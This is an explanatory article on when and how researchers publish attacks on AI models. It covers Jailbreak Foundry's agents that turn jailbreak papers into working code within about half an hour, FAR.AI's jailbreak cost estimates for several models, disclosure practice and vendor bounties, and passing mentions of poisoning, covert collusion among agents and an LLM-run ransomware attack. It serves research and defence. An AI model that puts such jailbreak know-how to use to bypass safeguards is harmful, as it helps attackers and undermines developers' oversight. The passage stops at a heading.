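# Publishing attack research on AI systems when agents can turn a paper into running code

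## What publication norms for attack research are

Publication norms for attack research are the shared rules, written or customary, for what researchers publish, when, and to whom after they find a way to make a system fail or misbehave. Every such rule depends on a guess about readers. A researcher who describes an attack in prose but withholds the code assumes that most people who might misuse the description can't turn it into working code or won't bother. That was reasonable when writing the code took skill and time. AI agents now do much of that work, so a rule that made sense for human readers may protect fewer people than it once did, and possibly nobody.

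### Terms

Attack research is the work of finding and demonstrating ways to make a system fail or misbehave. A team that gets a customer-service chatbot to reveal other people's records, and then writes up how it did so, is doing attack research. When the target is an AI model, the attack is often a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a user asks for help with a fraud, is refused, then rephrases the request and gets the help.

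Researchers score jailbreaks by attack success rate, the share of test requests on which the attack gets the forbidden output. The rate depends on how the test is run. Somebody, often another AI model, has to judge whether each answer counts, and *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that test settings vary a good deal from paper to paper. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. According to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

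An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out a task over many steps. For example, an agent might read a faulty program, change a line, run the tests and try again if they fail. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, such as a short program that crashes a web server through a bug the server's developer hasn't fixed.

### Why researchers publish attacks

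Defenders can't guard against an attack they don't know about. In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology and favoured releasing code where appropriate. They argue that criminals will always find time to rebuild an attack from a paper, while defenders are busy with alerts and incidents, so withholding code hinders defenders more than criminals. *FORGE* (2026), which covers attacks on AI agents that do research on the web, adds that journalists and scientists already rely on such agents, and that nobody can work on countermeasures without a description of the threat.

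The argument that publishing attack research helps defenders is sound in principle, but many papers do little to support it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated to include work from 2026) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. The most commonly cited benefit, in 72% of the papers, was that such agents make up for a shortage of human security testers or bring testing to people who can't afford it. Only 15% mentioned preparing defenders, and 31% gave defenders any countermeasures, most of which were generic advice.

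Publication also lets other people check a claim. A success rate that nobody can reproduce is weak evidence, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) gives this as one reason for releasing an automated jailbreak method. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues that regulators need evidence of what offensive agents can do before writing rules about them.

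Another reason to publish is to put pressure on vendors, the companies that make the flawed product. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, a guide from the oldest coordinating body for software flaws, includes customers' ability to demand action as part of the case for publishing everything. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, protects the group's freedom to publish partly to give developers a reason to fix problems.

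Researchers also want credit, though they write less about that in their ethics statements. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that academics who build attack tools have low budgets and strong incentives to publish. A norm that involves giving up a publication has to include some other reward. Software security has partly managed this. Lent and colleagues describe cash bounties and public leaderboards for people who report flaws to the vendor first.

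Another common argument for publishing is that the attack adds little to what is already available. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this argument for jailbreaks, since the code for most of them is already public, and both the automated jailbreak paper and the comparison of agents with security professionals make it for their own releases. Each may well be right about its own case, but if every author reasons this way, the field builds a large public library of attacks from many marginal contributions. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, want researchers to leave the argument out of the decision and ask what choice they would want the whole field to make. That is a strong reply to "someone else will publish it soon" but a weaker one to "this has been public for years", because no rule can withdraw what is already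 circulating.

### Why they hold back

The most obvious reason for these norms is misuse. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers used more than half of the widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. They take this as a reason to get information to defenders quickly, but it is an equally good reason to worry that disclosure helps attackers. Happe and colleagues report that in July 2026 a language model carried out an entire ransomware operation, the first documented case, and that an attacker used open-source agent software to break into Thailand's finance ministry. They don't trace either incident to a research paper, so the incidents show that the means for misuse exist but not how much published research contributed.

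Imitation is a slower problem. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that even a paper with no practical tools often leads to further work that makes the idea easier to use. People also imitate whole models. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version, partly to show that anyone determined enough could do the same.

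The hardest cases are flaws that nobody can fix. Disclosing a weakness does the most good when somebody can then remove it, which is usually possible in ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe note that a vendor can often write a fix within weeks and send it out by automatic update. They contrast this with a 2003 paper on a weakness in the master-key systems of large buildings. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

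Weaknesses in AI models are often hard to fix. Lent and colleagues write that a weakness may be spread throughout a model or require prohibitively expensive retraining to remove. If a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters and run it, old copies stay in use even after a better version is released. Transluce therefore reserves the right to withhold details that would mainly help attackers, especially for open-weight models. Attack agents also make it hard to wait for a fix before publishing. Someone who writes an exploit for a single flaw can warn the vendor first, but Happe and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't target a particular flaw, so there is no obvious vendor to warn. An agent also becomes more dangerous when a user switches it to a newer model, without any further work by its author.

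### What an author can choose

An author with a working attack has roughly six options: publish the full text with code, publish the text without code, publish with key details removed, delay publication, limit access to vetted readers, or publish nothing. Most releases combine several of these.

Even the most open publication norms usually have some limit. The automated jailbreak paper describes a plan to release code and trained models to everyone but withhold the attack prompts they generate, because using a finished prompt takes no skill or computing power. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) was published without its code, which its authors will consider safe to release once mitigations have made it useless. Defenders will also need the code less by then.

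Removing key details is a more selective approach, and researchers disagree about which details to remove. The *FORGE* team published evaluation code and a defence but withheld the optimised attack material and the tools for producing it, the parts that "would most directly lower the cost of real-world misuse". *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) did nearly the reverse, releasing the complete program that searches for jailbreaks but withholding the database of successful ones. Anyone who runs the program for long enough can presumably find their own jailbreaks, so withholding the database mainly adds to the computing time an attacker needs.

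Delay and gated access often go together. Before releasing any materials from *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), which describes an attack on AI agents, the researchers notified every affected model provider and product vendor they had tested and sent each a defence. They set a ninety-day embargo, longer where a fix was under way. After that, the full attack materials go only to people who request them and accept research-use terms, while the defence is in the paper for everyone. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards wear down over long conversations, researchers can ask the author for the prompts that worked. The author did not warn vendors, on the grounds that the general techniques were already well known. For both papers, access depends on a request to the authors and whatever checking they choose to do.

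Nobody can say how common it is for researchers to publish nothing, because the practice leaves few traces. CERT/CC notes that non-disclosure agreements sometimes enforce it. Openly withholding material is rare among published papers. Happe and Cito found that 39% released their source code and another 11% printed the offensive prompts, while 7% said that they were withholding code or restricting access to it for security reasons. The remaining 43% didn't mention availability.

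### Full and coordinated disclosure

Software security has long had two rival customs that combine these options. Under full disclosure, the person who finds a flaw publishes everything at once, usually including demonstration code, and gives the vendor little or no warning. Supporters believe this lets users judge their own risk and press the vendor for a fix.

Under coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor, and the two agree on a publication date, ideally after a fix is ready. If they can't agree on a date, the finder may publish everything anyway.

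Many people call the second custom "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC avoids the phrase because vendors use it to criticize finders who publish without a fix, and finders use it to criticize vendors who are slow to produce one. Both customs developed around flaws that a vendor can repair, and Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that AI researchers were borrowing the arguments without checking whether the same was true of flaws in AI.

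### Implementation cost

Implementation effort is the skilled work needed to turn a description of an attack into running code. Someone has to understand the paper, fill in what it leaves out, and write and debug the program. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as part of "absorption and application capacity", which is attackers' ability to understand and use a publication, and which limits how much the publication helps them. From this they derive a "Goldilocks zone". People with too little skill can't use a paper, and people with a great deal of skill would probably have found the attack themselves, so publication makes the most difference to those in between. The lower edge of the zone depends on what the author releases, and releasing working code extends the zone to people who could not have written that code themselves.

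Authors seldom name the effort of implementation as a safeguard, but withholding code protects people only to the extent that the code is hard to write. The effort required also screened people by character to some extent. Happe and colleagues point out that security professionals used to go through long training that included ethics, and that a newcomer with an AI model can skip all of it.

Withholding attack code was never a reliable safeguard. If Lent and colleagues are right about who has time to rebuild an attack, it stopped busy defenders but not determined criminals, and it was useful mainly against casual attackers, for whom agents change the most. Fang and colleagues' agents took 28.2 minutes on average to turn a jailbreak paper into working code, and InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can get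 from public clues about a software flaw to a working exploit. Where agents can do this, withholding the code delays attackers by perhaps half an hour. Withholding material that took a long search to find may delay them longer. Defenders can use the same agents, and since they lacked time, they stand to gain a good deal, provided a fix is available once they understand the attack.

### The cases

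The seven cases differ mainly in what keeps a reader from doing harm. *Jailbreak Foundry* comes first because it measured the effort needed to implement attacks, and its result casts doubt on the second case, the current practices of AI attack researchers, conferences and companies. Two cases come from the life sciences. One is the dispute in 2011 and 2012 over whether to cut methods out of finished papers on H5N1 bird flu. The other is the US rules from 2012 to 2026 on dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to do serious harm. Both contrast usefully with AI because, as Happe and colleagues note, a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, while an off-the-shelf AI model costs very little to start using. Two more cases come from software. A flaw in the open-source library cohttp tests how little information an agent needs,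 and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, uses the time allowed by a 90-day deadline as its safeguard. The last case is Claude Mythos, an AI model to which Anthropic limited access in April 2026, included because the restriction applies to the agent rather than to papers.

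## Jailbreak Foundry: turning attack papers into running code

Jailbreak Foundry is a system of AI agents that turns a paper describing a jailbreak into a program that runs the attack. The agents plan, write and check the code without a human programmer. Zhicheng Fang presented the system on 7 July 2026 at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, in the session *Oral 3F AI Safety & Jailbreaks*. Fang and colleagues built it to help people test models, but their results are also probably the best measurement so far of how much effort it takes to implement a published attack.

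### Speed and accuracy

Jailbreak Foundry took an average of 28.2 minutes per attack across 30 attacks from 26 papers, with a median of 25 minutes. The quickest run took three minutes and the slowest 96, and 82% finished within an hour. These times include writing and trying out the program, but not the longer test that measures its success rate.

Fang and colleagues don't report how long people take to do the same job, so the labour saved is hard to quantify. They say that existing test collections, where engineers add each attack by hand, include new attacks weeks or months after publication. But much of that delay may be time before an engineer starts work on the attack.

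The team ran each program under conditions as close as possible to those in the original paper and compared success rates. On average, the reproduced rates were 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, but this average hides the size of the gaps because overshoots and undershoots cancel out. The average gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and individual attacks ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 above it. Only two fell more than ten points short.

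When a more persistent agent retried the six attacks with the largest initial shortfalls, the average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Fang and colleagues conclude that the main problem was faulty implementation and that the papers contained enough information to work from.

A matching success rate doesn't prove that the agents built the same attack, since a different attack could score the same. The team therefore compared four of the programs with the original code by hand, and all four passed with minor differences. Four is a small sample, but faithfulness to the original matters much more to a scientist than to an attacker, who only needs a program that gets the forbidden output.

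There are two reasons to be careful with the half-hour figure. First, the agents built each attack on a shared library that handles routine jobs such as sending requests to models and keeping logs. On average, this library made up 82.5% of the code behind an attack. The 28.2 minutes don't include the time spent writing the library, though that only has to be done once, and the library is now public.

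The second is that the agents ran on late-2025 commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Better models have come out since, so the same job is probably faster today. An attacker might also prefer a model that no company can monitor. In a test on three attacks, the team replaced one commercial model at a time with Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model. Using it to write or check the code changed success rates by less than ten points. Using it to plan the work lowered the success rate by 54 points on the most complex attack but did not lower it on the simplest.

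### What withholding the code achieves

Twenty-two of the 30 attacks had usable code released by their authors, and the agents could consult it. For the other eight, the agents had only the paper. This makes it possible to ask how much protection researchers get from publishing a paper without the code.

The most direct evidence is a controlled test in which agents built each of five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper plus the authors' code, which they could read but did not run. The attacks built from the paper alone succeeded 66.5% of the time on average, and those built with the code succeeded 86.3% of the time. The average in the original papers was 77.0%. Having the code raised the success rate by between about 5 and about 49 percentage points, with small gains for simple attacks and large gains for those that needed a lot of supporting machinery. According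 to Fang and colleagues, the code mostly settled small choices that the papers had left open and added few new ideas.

The choice of attacks probably exaggerates the benefit of having code. The team picked recent methods, the attacks whose reproductions had most exceeded the published results, and one older attack for comparison. An attack that did unusually well with code is likely to show a large drop without it, partly by chance. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because the code for all five attacks was already public. The models may have seen some of it in training, which would make the text-only versions look better than they should.

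The success rates for all 30 attacks allow a second comparison. For the eight attacks that the agents built from text alone, the reproduced rate was on average about 4.5 points below the published one. For the 22 with code it was about 2.0 points above. These averages come from subtracting the published rate from the reproduced rate for each attack. Fang and colleagues also print a difference for each attack, but three of the printed differences don't match the two rates beside them. The rates look like the better guide, because they yield the overall average of +0.26 that the paper reports, while the printed differences would give +0.41. (The average gap of 5.7 points becomes 5.9 on the same basis.)

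| Attacks | Agents had | Published success (%) | Reproduced success (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five in the controlled test | Text only | 77.0 | 66.5 | −10.5 |
| The same five | Text and code | 77.0 | 86.3 | +9.3 |
| Eight without usable code | Text only | 90.0 | 85.6 | −4.45 |
| 22 with usable code | Text and code | 81.8 | 83.8 | +1.97 |

The eight and the 22 are different attacks, so the comparison between them is not controlled. The eight had higher published success rates, which left them more room to fall and less to rise. For three of the eight, the original researchers had people judge the answers, while Fang and colleagues used an AI model. Either factor could account for much of the difference between the two groups.

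For misuse risk, the reproduced success rates matter more than the gaps. The eight attacks built from text alone worked 85.6% of the time on average, and the least successful worked 75% of the time. Even the attack that lost 49 points without its code succeeded on about half of the test requests. Withholding code therefore made the agents' copies less reliable, sometimes much less, but didn't stop them from working.

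It also made them worse for defenders, who may well lose more than attackers do. An attacker can tolerate a program that works half the time, but a defender who tests a model with it will measure a success rate of about 51% where the original attack gets 100%. The defender will then conclude that the model is much safer than it is.

This evidence applies only to withholding code. The agents always had the full paper, including any attack material printed in it, so the experiments don't test what authors gain by cutting details from the text or holding back finished prompts.

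Most of the authors in this sample (22 of 30) had released code anyway, a somewhat lower proportion than in machine learning generally. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues found code for 87 of 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, another large conference. That code was often incomplete. Only 8% of the papers had code that their auditing agent could find for every result it traced.

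### Does it work on any jailbreak paper?

Fang and colleagues reproduced attacks from 26 papers, while their conference slides mention a collection of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone. They only considered papers that reported results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. That was sensible, since it gave them a published figure to compare with, but the 26 papers are not a random sample, so the results don't show that agents can turn any jailbreak paper into running code.

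All 30 attacks also work through text alone and need no access to a model's internals. Attacks that use images, or that compute their input from a model's internals, would need extra engineering that the team has left for later. The results are therefore little evidence of how easily an agent could implement those attacks.

The attacks were less effective against some newer models. For 28 of the 30 attacks, the team tried to match a published success rate on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now old models. The team also ran every attack against the same ten models under identical conditions. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o, 29.5% on GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in late 2025, and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company.

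Those averages are reassuring only if the attacker has to choose an attack without knowing which ones work. Six of the attacks failed completely on GPT-5.1, but the best one succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of them failed completely and one succeeded 82% of the time. When each attack took skilled work to implement, an attacker might have tried one or two and given up. At 28.2 minutes each, an agent could build all 30 in about 14 hours, and the attacker could keep whichever worked best. When implementation is this fast, the success rate of the best published attack matters more than the average.

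Nobody seems to have run the same 30 attacks on the models of mid-2026, but the research nonprofit FAR.AI has run a related test. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it tested four newer models on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, among other threats. Its toolkit automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI wanted to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field, and to estimate what finding it would cost an attacker.

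FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each, and $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every field tested. Some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

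Publishing another jailbreak of a familiar kind thus adds little risk for a well-defended model and perhaps more for a badly defended one. But FAR.AI withheld some attacks from its tests, and its headline costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expert work increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

### Agents and ordinary research papers

Results on ordinary papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents can't yet rebuild every piece of research from a written description. If they could, withholding code would be pointless for all attack research. *PaperBench* (2025), an early benchmark, tested whether agents could replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code. Later benchmarks have varied the materials agents are given.

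*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The best success rate was 41% for papers released with code, data and a trained model, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code. Each group contained different papers, so the missing code may not explain the whole drop, but the result is consistent with the five-attack test.

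The agents in *RECLAIM* often gave up early. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, and the most common mistake was to write out the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so an attacker could use better agents than the ones they tested.

Stronger models have trouble too. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed individual figures from 100 papers and gave agents an hour and part of one graphics processor to recreate each figure by redoing a version of the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both left plenty of room for improvement. A small model the team trained to direct GPT-5.5 did better than either, so poor judgement about how to run the experiment was part of the problem.

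Every agent in that study did worse on newer papers, and papers about language models were among the hardest. Falck and colleagues suspect that the models' training data contained less about recent work and that recent experiments need more computing power. The first explanation would matter for attack research because training data would also contain less about new jailbreaks. The Jailbreak Foundry results show no obvious decline for newer attacks. Of the three newest, from November and December 2025, one fell 16 points short of its published rate, one matched it and one exceeded it by 9. But three attacks is a very small sample, and the agents had the authors' code for all of them.

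Reproducing a paper's results is difficult partly because papers leave some choices unspecified. Frontier models scored just above 20% on *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) helps explain why. It examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 left open at least one choice that a reader would need to settle before reproducing the result. For one paper, twelve workable readings gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one of them recovered the published value of about 2.70.

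Two much larger efforts tried to reproduce papers from ICML 2026. In a 19-day event, 1,221 participants with coding agents examined 2,226 of them. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reported that at least one claim was verified in 51% of the papers and that 266, or about 12%, were fully reproduced. A group called SAI, co-founded by a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, reviewed the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation. According to the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), SAI completed 105 reproductions and confirmed more than 80% of the claims in eight of them. The median cost of a full reproduction was about $8,900.

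Agents do much better with jailbreaks partly because the programs are short. Those in Jailbreak Foundry ran from 101 to 1,385 lines, and none involved training a model. Another reason is that the target model responds immediately, so an agent soon finds out whether its program works.

A scientific reproduction also has to meet a stricter standard than a usable attack. Salunkhe and colleagues counted a run as a reproduction only if its result was within a set distance of the published number, and 76 of their 400 runs followed the method properly but fell outside that range. The largest shortfall in Jailbreak Foundry was an attack that succeeded 56% of the time, when the paper had reported 72%. An attacker could still use it, even though it reproduces the published result poorly.

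Agents can therefore turn papers into running code, but more reliably for some attacks than others, so the protection from withholding code depends on the kind of attack. Withholding code gives almost no protection for a text jailbreak that anyone can try through a chat window. Attacks that require training a model or running a long series of experiments are more like the papers in *RECLAIM*, and withholding their code probably still stops many attempts, though it will stop fewer as agents improve.

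Releasing code can also give an agent something to build on. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) ran an AI model over the published code and data of 4,452 economics articles. The model flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, and in 496 it found a way to make a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. Agents may also have improved on the original code in the five-attack test, where the versions built with that code beat the published success rates by 9.3 points on average.

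### Why the team built it and released it

Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry for defenders. Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, and collections of attacks for testing go out of date as soon as new papers appear. In a summary for general readers, they explain that a model may look safe against some attacks while failing badly against others. For example, a company that tested GPT-5.1 with only the six attacks that failed would not have known that another one worked 94% of the time.

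The paper's impact statement calls the system dual-use and warns that less engineering work "may lower the barrier for misuse". It advocates responsible deployment and release but doesn't specify what that would involve.

The team put the system's code in a public repository and opened a leaderboard where other researchers can submit attacks. The conference slides describe the audience as researchers and authorised red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The team also says in the slides that it does not publish "operational attack recipes". But anyone can download code from a public repository, authorised or not, and a tool that turns papers into working attacks is more useful than a recipe to someone with bad intentions.

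There is a reasonable case for the release. The attacks were already published, most of them with code. A shared tool that keeps up with the literature mainly helps defenders, because they need to test against as many attacks as possible, while an attacker needs only one that works. Anyone can also use a commercial coding agent, so an attacker who wants one particular jailbreak can probably get it without Jailbreak Foundry.

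Still, the system is much larger than any of the attacks it reproduces, and the results on ordinary papers suggest that agents would find it harder to rebuild from a description. Keeping it private, or giving it only to vetted testers, might have delayed misuse longer than withholding the code for any single jailbreak. Either choice would also have kept the tool from defenders the team could not easily identify.

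## How AI attack researchers, conferences and companies handle publication now

AI researchers have no shared rule for what to do with a working attack. Authors decide for themselves what to release, and conferences mostly ask them to explain the decision. Few companies that sell AI products mention jailbreaks in their reporting policies, and most that mention them refuse to treat them as flaws.

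### What published papers report

Lent and colleagues chose their 80 papers by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive for research on language processing, for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion". They left "attack" and "defense" out of the search to avoid skewing the results. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. The team checked whether each paper discussed ethics or misuse, reported contact with a vendor, and linked to working code.

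Forty-one of the 80 papers didn't discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Thirty-six percent had no usable code, because the authors hadn't released any, the link was broken or the repository was empty.

None of the papers mentioned coordinated disclosure, but that is probably less bad than it looks. Many of them attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older free models such as Google's BERT, so it wasn't obvious whom to tell. A team may also have written to a company without mentioning it in the paper. But some of the papers attacked OpenAI's commercial models, where it was clear whom to tell.

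The sample probably contains few jailbreak papers, because the search terms cover inputs altered to cause model errors, backdoors planted during training, and attempts to recover private data. Lent and colleagues also left out preprints, where many attack papers first appear. The review is therefore better evidence of the habits that language researchers brought to jailbreaking than of what jailbreak researchers do today.

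Those researchers disagreed about what could go wrong. Researchers who wrote about backdoors were the most likely to mention misuse, and those who wrote about altered inputs were the least likely. Some who proposed defences wrote that nobody could misuse their work, but one team warned that attackers could study its defence to get around it.

The 36% also includes both authors who withhold code to prevent misuse and authors who never got round to uploading it, and the two are hard to tell apart. Deliberate withholding is probably rarer, as Happe and Cito found it uncommon in papers on hacking agents.

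Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers give vendors 60 to 90 days' notice and say in the paper that they did. For an open-weight model, they suggest at least trying to alert whoever hosts or maintains it. They also say that authors who withhold code they consider too dangerous to release should explain why, and should ask themselves whether to publish the attack at all. That question matters more now that an agent can often build a text jailbreak without the authors' code.

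The review mentions one example of good practice from outside its sample. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model. They reported it to OpenAI and published after the company responded and reduced the risk.

### Different choices in 2026

*ADVERSA* reports getting past the safeguards of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in 4 of 15 test conversations. The paper withholds the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five test goals, but it releases most of what produced the attacks, including the evaluation code and a large language model trained to write attack prompts.

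The whole experiment took 65 minutes on four high-end graphics processors, and three of the four jailbreaks worked on the first prompt. Withholding the original prompts stops people from copying them, but anyone with similar hardware could presumably use the released model to find new ones in about the same time.

The author did not warn the three companies because the techniques were already well known. That is a fair description of the techniques, but a company can still learn something from a prompt that works on its latest model, and sending it an email takes very little effort.

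In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found that short phrases can make language models built on a design called Mamba lose information from earlier in a text. They released their benchmark and code, and argue that secrecy would leave practitioners unaware of a threat that determined attackers could discover anyway.

Their argument is stronger for this flaw than for most jailbreaks. The weakness comes from the way Mamba processes text, so a quick patch is unlikely, and anyone choosing a model needs to know about it. The same team has also developed a detector that defenders can use, which scored 99.3% on a measure combining missed attacks and false alarms. Le Mercier and colleagues encourage others who find flaws with their tools to follow coordinated disclosure, but their ethics section doesn't mention contact with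 AI21 Labs or NVIDIA, whose models they tested.

Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) also chose open release in *AVISE*. They turned a published jailbreak into an automated test with 25 cases, and all nine models they tried were vulnerable to some degree. They built the tool so that companies could test their own systems, but anyone can download it.

Ghanem (2026) plans to make public the detector and benchmark from *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, but to share the strongest attack materials only with vetted researchers who accept a use agreement. As with *Voluntary Servitude*, authors have to do the vetting themselves, usually without training.

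In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed fifty papers on attacks and defences involving diffusion models, which generate text or images by gradually removing noise. They also found that publication practices varied. Some authors released code openly, some put it under embargo, and some included a disclosure statement. Alotaibi and Ahmed don't say which practice is right, but they write that the field would benefit from "a more uniform norm". They suggest that researchers consider contacting model providers before release, particularly when an attack works on commercial systems already in use.

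### What conferences ask of authors

Conferences are well placed to set a uniform norm because researchers rely on them to publish their work. So far they have mostly required authors to explain their choices. The rules below are from the 2025 conferences, and organisers revise them every year.

IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, came closest to a rule on disclosure. It required authors who had found a vulnerability in a deployed system to describe what they had done or planned to do about it. The organisers thought authors could ethically publish 45 to 90 days after notifying vendors, and wanted longer delays only in exceptional cases.

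USENIX Security, another leading security conference, required authors to discuss ethics. It also expected them to share their code and data or justify not doing so.

The machine learning conferences were less specific. NeurIPS had authors fill in a checklist, where they could answer "no" to the question about releasing code unless the code was central to the contribution, as it is for a new benchmark. NeurIPS also asked what safeguards they had put in place before releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. The guidance suggested gating access and publishing defences alongside attacks.

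ICML required a statement of broader impact, but gave authors a stock sentence to use if they saw nothing worth highlighting. The ACL conferences, the main ones for language research, asked authors in a checklist whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work. Neither ICML nor the ACL conferences specified how long before publication authors should notify vendors.

A general duty to behave ethically doesn't seem to change much by itself. Lent and colleagues point out that authors at major conferences already have to follow the code of ethics of the ACM, the largest professional society for computing, but half of the papers in their sample passed peer review without discussing ethics.

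Rules on open research can also discourage authors from withholding attack code. If sharing is the default, an author who withholds code has to justify the decision to reviewers who may want to run it. This is especially hard with a jailbreak benchmark, because the attacks are the contribution and reviewers can hardly assess the benchmark without them.

The same pressure to release code exists outside the formal rules. Alotaibi and Ahmed assessed the quality of papers for their survey with eight questions, one of which was whether the authors had released code or something else that others could reproduce. Lent and colleagues also count missing code as a shortcoming. Both are right to value reproducibility, but a researcher who withholds an attack out of caution does worse on either measure.

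Conferences could reduce this conflict by letting reviewers check a paper's claims against code that authors keep private. Other researchers would still have to trust the reviewers, who rarely have time to test code thoroughly.

### What companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied how 264 AI vendors handle outsiders' reports of flaws. They took the vendors from product lists published by the research firm Gartner, then looked for a reporting policy on each company's website, on bug bounty platforms (where companies offer payment for reports of flaws) and through search engines. They found no public reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). About 40% offered rewards, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave little more than a contact address.

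Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Eleven mentioned jailbreaks; three of those vendors accepted jailbreak reports and eight excluded them. The paper's 27% acceptance rate is a share of those eleven. Vendors that openly accept jailbreak reports make up about 1% of the whole sample.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
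| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (instructions slipped into a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by a model | 1 | 6 |

Companies are most willing to hear about flaws that expose customers' data or company property, and least willing to hear about what a model writes.

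A company may accept reports of AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. The company behind the coding tool Cursor didn't list AI flaws in its policy but still fixed one that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Some companies also run private programmes that Piao and colleagues couldn't see. The policies also change quickly. The study ended in August 2025, and most of the AI-related changes it recorded were from 2023 or later.

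Policies from 2026 suggest that the largest companies now divide jailbreaks into two groups. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of 7 May 2026 excludes jailbreaks from rewards but gives an email address for reporting them. The company has paid for some jailbreaks separately. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against new safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It mainly wanted those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

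OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine, but the company may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. According to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, OpenAI also runs private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. In one of these, the *Bio Bug Bounty*, it raised the reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards from $25,000 to $50,000.

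These programmes give researchers a reason to report the most dangerous jailbreaks before publishing them. They do much less for an academic whose attack works on some harmful requests but not others, or who wasn't invited. That researcher can send an email, but can't expect a reward or a date for a fix.

Anthropic also asks people who report a vulnerability not to disclose even its existence until the company gives written permission. It supports researchers' right to publish and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but its policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, which a researcher with a conference date would want. Jailbreaks fall outside the programme, so it isn't clear that the request applies to them.

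### Why a jailbreak is hard to disclose like a software bug

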